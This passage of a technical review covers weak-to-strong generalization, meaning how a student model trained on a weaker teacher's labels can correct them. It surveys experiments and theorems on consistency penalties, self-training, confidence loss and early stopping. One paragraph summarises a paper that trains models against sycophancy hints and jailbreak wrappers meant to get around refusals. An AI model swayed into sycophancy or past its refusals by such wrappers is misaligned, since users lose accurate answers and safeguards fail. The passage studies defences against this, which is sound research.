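Lang and colleagues wrote that adversarial training has "fairly limited value" for correction, which was one of their reasons for replacing worst-case consistency with an average-case condition. Their evidence is a large comparison in *Characterizing the Impacts of Semi-supervised Learning for Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which covers eight data sets where hand-written rules supply the labels.

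Several rules can apply to the same text, so Li and colleagues combined the rules' outputs into one pseudolabel with Snorkel, a statistical model of how reliable each rule is. They then varied whether to discard doubtful pseudolabels, whether to let the student replace pseudolabels during training, and whether to use the unlabelled inputs through a semi-supervised method such as VAT or UDA. For the text tasks, the student was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned in full. A small vector can't be added to a sentence, so VAT altered RoBERTa's internal representation of the text instead.

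The table gives percentage accuracies for five of the data sets. The two right-hand columns show results for the best combination of the other choices, first without any semi-supervised method and then with VAT.

| Data set | Teacher | Ordinary training | Best without VAT or similar | Best with VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 74.4 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| Yelp | 75.4 | 92.5 | 96.1 | 95.8 |
| AGNews | 82.5 | 86.7 | 88.3 | 88.3 |
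| TREC | 60.0 | 64.6 | 74.8 | 74.3 |
| Chemprot | 58.0 | 57.2 | 60.0 | 60.5 |

(The teacher's accuracy is for the training texts that the rules labelled, and the student's is for all test texts, so the comparison between them is approximate.)

VAT changed the result by at most half a point in either direction. UDA, which Li and colleagues could apply to three of these data sets, added 0.2 to 0.5 points. Ordinary training produced a student that was 13 points more accurate than its teacher on IMDb and 17 points more accurate on Yelp. These students corrected many errors without a consistency penalty, and that part of the evidence supports Lang and colleagues.

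VAT seemed to do better on the Spouse data set, where the task is to find mentions of married couples and the rules label only 26 per cent of the texts. It raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 33.2 to 43.7. But the score without VAT had a standard deviation of 10.5 points across three runs, which is as large as the gain. A form of self-training with no consistency penalty scored higher than VAT, at 53.1.

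The gains were steadier for small networks trained on RoBERTa's frozen features. VAT added 1.3 points on IMDb, 1.0 on AGNews and 8.5 on Spouse, all much larger than the variation between runs. On the other five data sets, it changed the score by less than a point.

### What the comparison leaves open

These results are weaker evidence against consistency training than they appear, because Li and colleagues applied the penalty only to inputs without a pseudolabel. Either no rule covered these inputs or the training procedure had discarded their labels. The correction theorem requires the student to be consistent at correctly pseudolabelled inputs. The penalty may also improve consistency at those inputs, but only indirectly.

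In most of these tasks, using the unlabelled texts also could not have improved accuracy much, whether through consistency training or another method. Li and colleagues checked this by training one student on true labels for all the training texts and another on true labels for only the texts that the rules covered. On the six data sets where they could make this comparison, the accuracies differed by less than 2.5 points.

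There was plenty of room to correct wrong labels. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, the best student reached 76.5 per cent, while a student trained on true labels reached 96.6 per cent. On Chemprot, a set of texts on relations between chemicals and proteins, the figures were 60.5 and 89.4 per cent. A penalty on the pseudolabelled texts might have closed some of these gaps, but the experiment didn't include one.

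Li and colleagues chose the penalty's weight from values between 0.001 and 1, and the size of the alterations from values between 0.000001 and 5. If the penalty hurt accuracy on the validation set, this search could also have picked settings at which the penalty did almost nothing. The VAT column would then look much like the column without VAT, which it does. We can't tell from the accuracies whether a strong penalty would have made these students more consistent but less accurate.

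### When the student has already copied the rules

A penalty made a much bigger difference in an earlier study by Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2020), *Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Model with Weak Supervision*. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa on labels from rules, and five of their seven data sets are in the previous table. The methods they tested include FreeLB and SMART, which are forms of adversarial training for language models, and their own method, COSINE, which is a kind of self-training.

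This table puts their accuracies next to the ones that Li and colleagues later obtained when they too combined the rules by majority vote:

| Data set | Yu: ordinary | Yu: early stopping | Yu: FreeLB | Yu: SMART | Yu: COSINE | Li: ordinary | Li: COSINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 82.3 | 84.6 | 85.1 | 86.1 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 87.6 |
| IMDb | 72.6 | 83.6 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 90.5 | 85.9 | 88.4 |
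| Yelp | 74.9 | 81.8 | 85.7 | 88.6 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 94.5 |
| TREC | 62.3 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 68.2 | 82.6 | 66.9 | 71.6 |
| Chemprot | 44.8 | 51.3 | 45.7 | 48.3 | 54.4 | 57.4 | 58.9 |

On IMDb, FreeLB raised accuracy by 15 points over ordinary training, and SMART raised it by 14. The rules that served as the teacher were right on 74.5 per cent of the reviews they labelled. The ordinary student, at 72.6 per cent, did not improve on them, but both adversarially trained students were well above them. On Chemprot, FreeLB raised accuracy by 0.9 points, but the student remained slightly below the rules, which were right 46.5 per cent of the time.

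Stopping training early, without a penalty, also gave much of the benefit. It raised the score by an average of 5.2 points across all seven data sets, compared with 5.9 for FreeLB and 6.9 for SMART. On Chemprot, early stopping did better than both.

Early stopping is probably also the main reason the two studies disagree. Li and colleagues stopped every run, including ordinary training, when performance on a validation set no longer improved. Their ordinary student reached 85.9 per cent on IMDb and 90.4 per cent on Yelp, about 13 and 16 points above the ordinary student of Yu and colleagues, with rules of nearly the same accuracy and coverage. With this higher baseline, the gain from COSINE shrank from 18 points to 2.5 on IMDb and from 21 points to 4 on Yelp. Other training settings differed too, so early stopping may not explain all of this. But it is a plausible cause, because a network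 tends to learn the general pattern before the teacher's individual mistakes. If training ends in between, the student copies fewer mistakes, so a penalty has fewer to prevent.

If that's right, the value of a consistency penalty depends on whether true labels are available for a validation set. With true labels, one can detect when the student starts to copy the teacher and stop training then. Without them, which is the situation the theorems address, the validation set has to use pseudolabels, and a student that copies the teacher exactly gets a perfect score.

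It is still doubtful that FreeLB worked in the way the theorems describe. It alters a text's representation but keeps the text's original pseudolabel, so, like standard adversarial training, it should also spread the teacher's mistakes. Yet FreeLB improved results on IMDb as much as SMART, which, unlike FreeLB, compares the student's predictions with each other. Perhaps both methods mainly made it harder for the network to memorise individual labels. Comparing flip rates with and without each method might have settled this, but Yu and colleagues report only accuracy and F1.

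### Similar labels instead of similar texts

COSINE had the highest accuracy in the study by Yu and colleagues on all seven data sets, and it includes a term that looks like a consistency penalty. It begins with ordinary training and early stopping. The student then labels every text, with or without a rule, and trains on its own labels where it is confident, updating them from time to time. While it does so, a contrastive term adjusts its internal representations. For two confidently labelled texts at a distance $d$ from each other, the term is

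$$W d^2 + (1 - W)\,\big[\max(0,\, m - d)\big]^2,$$

where $W$ is 1 if the texts have the same label and 0 if they don't, and $m$ is a fixed margin. It pulls texts with the same label together and pushes texts with different labels at least $m$ apart.

A neighbour penalty encourages the student to give the same label to two texts that mean the same. The contrastive term instead encourages similar representations for texts that already have the same label. Suppose the student confidently labels the "incredible burden" review positive and its "horrible burden" paraphrase negative. The contrastive term pushes their representations further apart, which makes the mistake harder to correct, whereas a neighbour penalty would penalise the difference in labels. If the student has already corrected its label for the first review, the contrastive term pulls the two representations together and helps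 to preserve the correction. Its effect therefore depends on how many mistakes the student has corrected by the time self-training starts.

Yu and colleagues removed the parts of COSINE in turn on five data sets. Removing the contrastive term lowered the score by 1.3 to 4.3 points. They also removed it together with two other parts, one that gives uncertain predictions less weight and one that discourages overconfidence. This lowered accuracy on Yelp from 96.0 to 82.6 per cent, close to the 81.8 per cent that early stopping alone achieved.

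COSINE's results on TREC also show how much harder a rule's mistakes are to correct than random ones. When Yu and colleagues changed labels at random, COSINE came close to the accuracy of full supervision as long as less than 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. The rules for TREC are wrong on 36 per cent of the questions they label, but COSINE trained with these rules reached 82.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.7 per cent for a student trained on true labels.

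### Trusting the student's own predictions

Burns and colleagues saw the same kind of overfitting in language models trained on labels from much weaker models. On some tasks, the student's accuracy on true labels rose at first and then fell as training continued, even within a single pass through the data. Stopping at the peak helped, but finding the peak required true labels, so this method can't be used when only the teacher's labels are available.

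Their remedy was an auxiliary confidence loss. Let $p(x)$ be the student's probabilities for an input, $\hat y(x)$ the label that the student itself currently favours, and CE the cross-entropy. The loss is

$$(1 - \lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\tilde y(x),\, p(x)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\hat y(x),\, p(x)\big).$$

The first term pulls the student towards the pseudolabel. The second makes the student more confident in its own answer, which lets it keep that answer when it disagrees with the teacher. The weight $\lambda$ grows early in training, once the student has had some time to learn the task. On standard language tasks, with the largest difference in size between teacher and student, the student typically closed about a quarter of the accuracy gap between the teacher and the same student trained on true labels. Adding the second term raised that share to nearly 80 per cent.

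It is not evidence for neighbour consistency, however, because the loss never compares two inputs. If a student copies every one of the teacher's labels with complete confidence, then $\hat y(x) = \tilde y(x)$ everywhere and both terms of the loss are zero, however often the student's label changes between paraphrases. A neighbour penalty would increase with each such change.

The confidence loss could still make a student more consistent as a side effect, because confident predictions are usually harder to flip. It resembles the last step in the experiments of Wei and colleagues, which also reduces the influence of doubtful pseudolabels and rewards confidence. But Wei and colleagues also applied VAT to the same inputs, and VAT could turn the extra confidence into agreement between neighbours. Burns and colleagues used no such term, so any consistency in their students must have come from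 pretraining and the confidence loss.

### Consistent language models without a weaker teacher

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, trains language models directly for consistency across prompts. It adds irrelevant material to prompts, such as a hint about which answer the user prefers or a wrapper meant to get around the model's refusals, and trains the model to respond as it did to the original prompt. One version compares the written responses and another compares the model's internal activations. Both made Gemini models less sensitive to the added text.

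This is a gain in consistency, and also in accuracy where the original response was right. But the training target is the model's own earlier response, and no weaker teacher is involved. If the model answers the original prompt wrongly, successful training makes it give the same wrong answer to both versions. The fine-tuning that reduced flips in the chest X-ray model from 74 to 13 per cent of questions also improved consistency, with no weaker teacher to correct.

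Pawelczyk and colleagues come closer to the setting of the theorems, since their students do learn from smaller models. Ordinary fine-tuning passed on little robustness, but the transfer improved significantly when they added a robustness term to the training of both the teacher and the student. This suggests that training a student for robustness can make it more robust, even when its labels come from a weaker model. But because they measured performance on altered texts and not how often predictions flipped, the improvement could also come from higher accuracy overall.

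## Can correction be guaranteed without a consistency condition?

Worst-case consistency is not strictly necessary for correction. Suppose that 100 inputs of one true class form 20 groups of five mutual neighbours, and that the teacher mislabels one input in each group. A student that corrects one of these mistakes and copies the other 19 reduces the error from 20 to 19 per cent, even though it is inconsistent at 95 of the 100 inputs.

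A theorem that guarantees near-complete correction can imply consistency without assuming it. If the student gives different labels to two neighbours of the same true class, it is wrong about at least one of them. If random neighbours have the same distribution as random inputs, the average flip rate is at most twice the student's error rate, so a student with an error rate of 1 per cent has an average flip rate of at most 2 per cent, however it was trained.

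### When disagreement equals improvement

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) studies students that predict numbers, and measures error by the mean squared difference. The student has a fixed representation of the inputs from pretraining, and fine-tuning chooses a function to apply to it from some set. This set must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The set of linear functions is one example.

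Write $E(f, g)$ for the mean squared difference between two functions. If the true function $y$ is in the set, and the student $f$ is the available function closest to the teacher $\tilde y$, then

$$E(f, y) \leq E(\tilde y, y) - E(f, \tilde y).$$

The last term is the student's misfit to the teacher. The trivial bound adds the student's disagreement to the teacher's error, but this bound subtracts the misfit.

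The proof is geometric and treats the student, the teacher and the truth as three points. If the angle at the student were less than 90 degrees, a small step from the student towards the truth would also bring it closer to the teacher. Convexity allows that step, so the student would not have been the closest function to the teacher. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the inequality. For linear functions the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit. Charikar and colleagues found that the gain and the misfit were nearly equal in experiments on synthetic data and on molecular properties such as solubility.

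The student can't copy the teacher when the teacher's function is outside the set of functions the student can learn. If the function is in that set, the misfit between student and teacher is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain. The true function must also be in the set, or close to it. In an experiment that swapped the weak and strong models, so that the student had the worse representation, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy rather than its gain.

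The theorem needs no expansion condition, but it guarantees only a lower squared error, not fewer wrong labels, as an earlier example shows. The teacher was right about all seven members of one group and wrong about two of the three in another. Let 1 stand for the correct label and 0 for the wrong one, and let the student choose one number per group. The best fit to the teacher's labels is 1 for the large group and 1/3 for the small one. The student's squared error is then 0.133, which is the teacher's 0.2 minus the misfit of 0.067, as the theorem requires. But if we round 1/3 to the nearest label, the student is wrong about all three members of the small group, so it gets 30 per cent of the labels wrong, compared with the teacher's 20 per cent.

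*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other losses, including cross-entropy, and so to classification. It also relaxes convexity by allowing combinations of $k$ strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as $k$ grows. But the gain is still measured in the loss. With cross-entropy, the best fit for the small group is again 1/3, and the student still mislabels it.

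### Fitting every wrong label

A student can also correct its teacher's labels when it can represent the teacher perfectly. Wu and Sahai (2024) prove this for linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*. A few of the student's features have high variance, and one of them determines the true label. The rest have low variance and far outnumber the training examples. The teacher uses a subset of these features, in which the high-variance ones stand out less.

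The teacher learns from $n$ true labels, and the student from $n^u$ pseudolabels, with $u > 1$. Both use the smallest weights that fit all their training labels exactly, so the student reproduces every mistake in its training set. But in some settings, the student's error on new inputs approaches zero as $n$ grows, while the teacher's approaches 50 per cent.

This is possible because the teacher's mistakes depend on a great many low-variance features, and the student has too few examples to learn that dependence. It can memorise the mistakes without repeating them on new inputs. Each pseudolabel also carries a little information about the true label, and this accumulates. On a new input, the student's score behaves like $\lambda$ times the true signal plus independent noise of standard size, so its accuracy is

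$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan(\lambda).$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is 75 per cent, and at $\lambda = 10$ about 97 per cent.

The theorem says when $\lambda$ grows without limit. Let the student have $n^p$ features, of which $n^r$ have high variance and together account for a share $n^{-q}$ of the total variance. Let $q_w$ and $r_w$ be the corresponding exponents for the teacher. Within the range that the theorem covers, the student's error goes to zero if

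$$u > q_w + r_w - \min\{1 - r,\; p + 1 - 2(q + r)\},$$

and to 50 per cent if $u$ is below this threshold. For example, with $p = 2$, $q = 0.85$, $r = 0.5$, $q_w = 1$ and $r_w = 0.4$, the threshold is 1.1, and the theorem applies up to $u = 1.35$. For $n = 1{,}000$, that would be roughly 2,000 to 11,000 pseudolabels and a million features. These are only orders of magnitude, since the theorem describes a limit. In simulations with $n = 50$, accuracy rose gradually and didn't jump at a threshold.

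The expansion theorems are of little use for such a teacher. Wei and colleagues require its error to be below a third in every class, and the coefficient of inconsistency in the simplified bound by Lang and colleagues grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1/2. Covering this case requires a very specific data model. Wu and Sahai argue that the sharp transition also depends on the true label aligning with a high-variance direction, which they say is rare in practice.

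### Regularization that the teacher lacked

Ridge regression fits a linear function while penalising large weights. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Moniri and Hassani use it for both teacher and student. The inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and the teacher's training labels are a linear function of the input plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If $\gamma_t$ is the teacher's number of features divided by its number of training examples, its best penalty is

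$$\lambda_t^* = \sigma^2\gamma_t.$$

If the teacher's penalty is at least this large, the student can never have a lower squared error than the teacher. If it is smaller, the student can compensate with its own penalty. When the student has more pseudolabelled examples than features, any small enough positive penalty works. With fewer examples than features, the penalty must lie between two limits, and for some settings no penalty works.

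Take $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\gamma_t = 1/4$ and a teacher with no penalty. If the true weights have a squared length of 1, the teacher's error is 1/3, not counting the noise in the labels. Give the student so many pseudolabels that sampling error is negligible. Without a penalty it recovers the teacher's weights exactly, which makes it a perfect copy. A penalty of $\lambda_s$ divides all those weights by $1 + \lambda_s$, and at $\lambda_s = 1/3$ the error falls to 1/4. (A teacher with the best penalty would have had an error of about 0.24.)

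However, dividing every weight by 4/3 doesn't correct any labels when the sign of the score determines the class. The student's predictions have a better size, but it still misclassifies the same inputs.

A second mechanism in the paper changes the direction of the weights as well. Here the student's penalty is lighter along a useful direction learned in pretraining, and the student can outperform even a teacher with the best ridge penalty. In a third, the task combines an easy pattern and a hard one. The teacher learns only the easy pattern, while the student has already learned the hard one in pretraining. The student then learns the easy pattern from one training step on the teacher's labels without losing the hard one, although Moniri and Hassani warn that too much training could erase it. This last theorem shows that the student's weights respond to both patterns, but it doesn't bound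 the student's error.

### Stopping before the mistakes arrive

Early stopping can have a similar effect to a penalty. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analyse two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and fixed, and only the output weights are trained. The student is not pretrained and differs from the teacher only in having many more random features.

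Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate how such a student's error changes during training, for an infinitely wide student and a teacher that is the best fit its own features allow. The teacher's function is a sum of components, and after time $t$ the student has learned a share

$$1 - e^{-\psi t}$$

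of a component with learning speed $\psi$. At $t = 5$, for instance, it has learned 99 per cent of a component with $\psi = 1$ but only 5 per cent of one with $\psi = 0.01$. If the true function lies in the fast components and much of the teacher's error in the slow ones, stopping at the right time filters out much of the error. If training never stops, the student ends up with exactly the teacher's error.

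If the true function is scaled so that its mean square is 1, the student's squared error can't be lower than $L^2$, where $L$ is the teacher's squared error. For example, if the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's can't be below 0.01. Because the teacher is a best fit, the part of its prediction that matches the truth is $1 - L$ times the true function. A student that removed everything else would still predict only $1 - L$ times the true function, which gives a squared error of $L^2$. Medvedev and colleagues proved this lower bound, and Oliveira and Paquette show that the student can match it up to a constant factor when the true function is a single spherical harmonic, the sphere's equivalent of a sine wave.

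Unlike in the ridge example, this kind of filtering could also correct labels, because a scaled-down copy of the true function has the right sign everywhere. But the theorems concern squared error, and the results for ReLU networks depend on an unproven assumption that the random features behave like Gaussian ones. When the true function has several components, the best stopping times can conflict, which may make the improvement smaller.

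An explicit penalty can also make error fall faster. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that the student's error can follow a better scaling law than the teacher's, which is impossible in linear regression without a penalty.

### What each guarantee costs

| Guarantee | Data | Student | What improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | Neighbour links between correct and wrong pseudolabels | Any type, if consistent and a reasonable fit | Share of wrong labels |
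| Misfit | Any distribution | Convex set containing the truth, best fit to the teacher | Squared error or a similar loss |
| Overparameterized classifier | Gaussian, with a few high-variance directions | Linear, smallest weights that fit every pseudolabel | Share of wrong labels |
| Ridge regression | Gaussian, with a linear true function | Linear, with a penalty that the teacher lacked | Squared error |
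| Random features | Uniform on a sphere, in the main results | Very wide, with training stopped at the right time | Squared error |

Only the expansion theorems and the result of Wu and Sahai guarantee fewer wrong labels, and only the expansion theorems do so without assuming a particular distribution and model. The misfit theorem makes even weaker assumptions about the data, but it guarantees only lower squared error, which is weaker than pseudolabel correction as defined here. Consistency is therefore a sufficient condition that allows a more general guarantee, and the other theorems replace it with more specific assumptions.

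### Could these mechanisms produce consistency?

Limited capacity can enforce consistency directly. A student that can't tell two neighbours apart must give them the same label, as in co-training. However, the limit has to be the right kind. The bag-of-words student for film reviews has very little capacity, but it can still represent the teacher's rule exactly, including its errors.

Regularization doesn't necessarily make a student's labels consistent. If a linear student has weights $w$, its score changes by at most $\|w\|r$ between neighbours a distance $r$ apart, so small weights give neighbours similar scores. The neighbours can still get different labels, because halving every weight halves both the scores and the differences between them, leaving the labels unchanged. A penalty makes labels more consistent only if it reduces the differences between neighbours by a larger proportion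 than it reduces the scores.

Early stopping more plausibly makes the student consistent, at least in the random-feature model on a sphere. In that model, the student tends to learn slowly varying components faster, so stopping early gives nearby points similar outputs. The predicted label can still differ between nearby points where the output is close to zero.

Early stopping might make a fine-tuned language model consistent under paraphrase, but this is conjecture. It would do so if training picked up what paraphrases have in common before the wording that separates them. None of these theorems shows that training follows this order, and the teacher's rule may also be simple enough for the student to learn early. Wu and Sahai suggest a looser connection, in which several of these theories, including the one by Lang and colleagues, describe training that strengthens the true direction and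 weakens false ones.

### Links from easy patterns to hard ones

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* keeps the consistency condition. Unlike the student in Moniri and Hassani's third mechanism, its student learns the hard pattern during training, from the overlapping inputs described earlier. Its theorem assumes expansion from correctly labelled overlapping inputs to mislabelled inputs that contain only the hard pattern.

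For one true class, let $\varepsilon_2$ be the teacher's error on the hard-only inputs and $D_H$ the student's disagreement with the teacher there. Let $D_O$ and $\rho_O$ be the student's disagreement and inconsistent share on the correctly labelled overlapping inputs. The student's error on the hard-only inputs is then at most

$$D_H + \varepsilon_2 - 2c\,\varepsilon_2\,(1 - D_O - \rho_O).$$

With $\varepsilon_2 = D_H = 0.4$, $c = 0.8$ and $D_O = 0.05$, the bound is $0.192 + 0.64\rho_O$. It reaches the teacher's error when the student is inconsistent on about 33 per cent of the overlapping inputs.

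To find overlapping inputs in real data, the paper's method first sets aside inputs on which the teacher has low confidence, since these are probably hard-only. It then searches the rest for inputs whose representations align closely with that of a hard-only input. In the experiments, students generally became more accurate as the share of overlapping inputs rose, but could be less accurate than their teachers when there were too few. In a simulation with known patterns, most of the improvement was on hard-only inputs, as the theory predicts. But a student could also learn the hard pattern statistically, from many mostly correct labels, so these results don't show that labels spread between neighbours.

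### Will a strong enough student copy its teacher anyway?

The LessWrong post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues that correction must eventually fail as the gap between student and teacher grows. Lang and colleagues explain correction by the student's inability to fit the teacher's mistakes without making others. But a sufficiently powerful student can model the teacher itself, mistakes included, and with unlimited pseudolabels that model will predict the labels best.

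The post grants that a student must be much stronger than its teacher, not just somewhat stronger, to be guaranteed to imitate it. For example, a teacher might be undecided between "always heads" and "always tails" and choose between them at random, separately for each label. Its labels would then look like tosses of a fair coin. A student that has both of the teacher's hypotheses, and many others, may still have no hypothesis for a fair coin, in which case it can't imitate the labels exactly.

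The theorems above partly support the objection. The random-feature student copies its teacher if training never stops, and Wu and Sahai expect a student to imitate its teacher once pseudolabels far outnumber features. EleutherAI, a research organisation, also notes that correction depends on the student not predicting its teacher's labels too well.

Capacity alone doesn't determine whether a student copies its teacher's errors. The student in the random-feature theorem is infinitely wide, but it can still reduce the teacher's error to about the square of that error if training stops early enough. Wu and Sahai's student can represent its teacher perfectly, yet it generalizes correctly over a range of sample sizes. In these models, students copy the errors when they have the capacity to do so, enough training or data, and too little regularization.

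The objection also assumes that training rewards only agreement with the teacher, but the objective of Wei and colleagues penalises inconsistency too. If their assumptions hold and no alteration changes the true label, a copy of the teacher scores worse than the true labelling, however much capacity the student has. Extra capacity could still help a student satisfy the penalty that researchers use in practice while remaining inconsistent on alterations that the penalty doesn't cover.

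The post proposes capping the teacher's total influence, so that each additional pseudolabel counts for less than the last. As with early stopping and ridge penalties, the difficulty is deciding how much influence to allow. In the random-feature model, the right stopping time depends on the true function, and in ridge regression, the useful range of penalties depends on the noise in the teacher's training labels. The language-model experiments that stopped at the best moment required true labels to find it.
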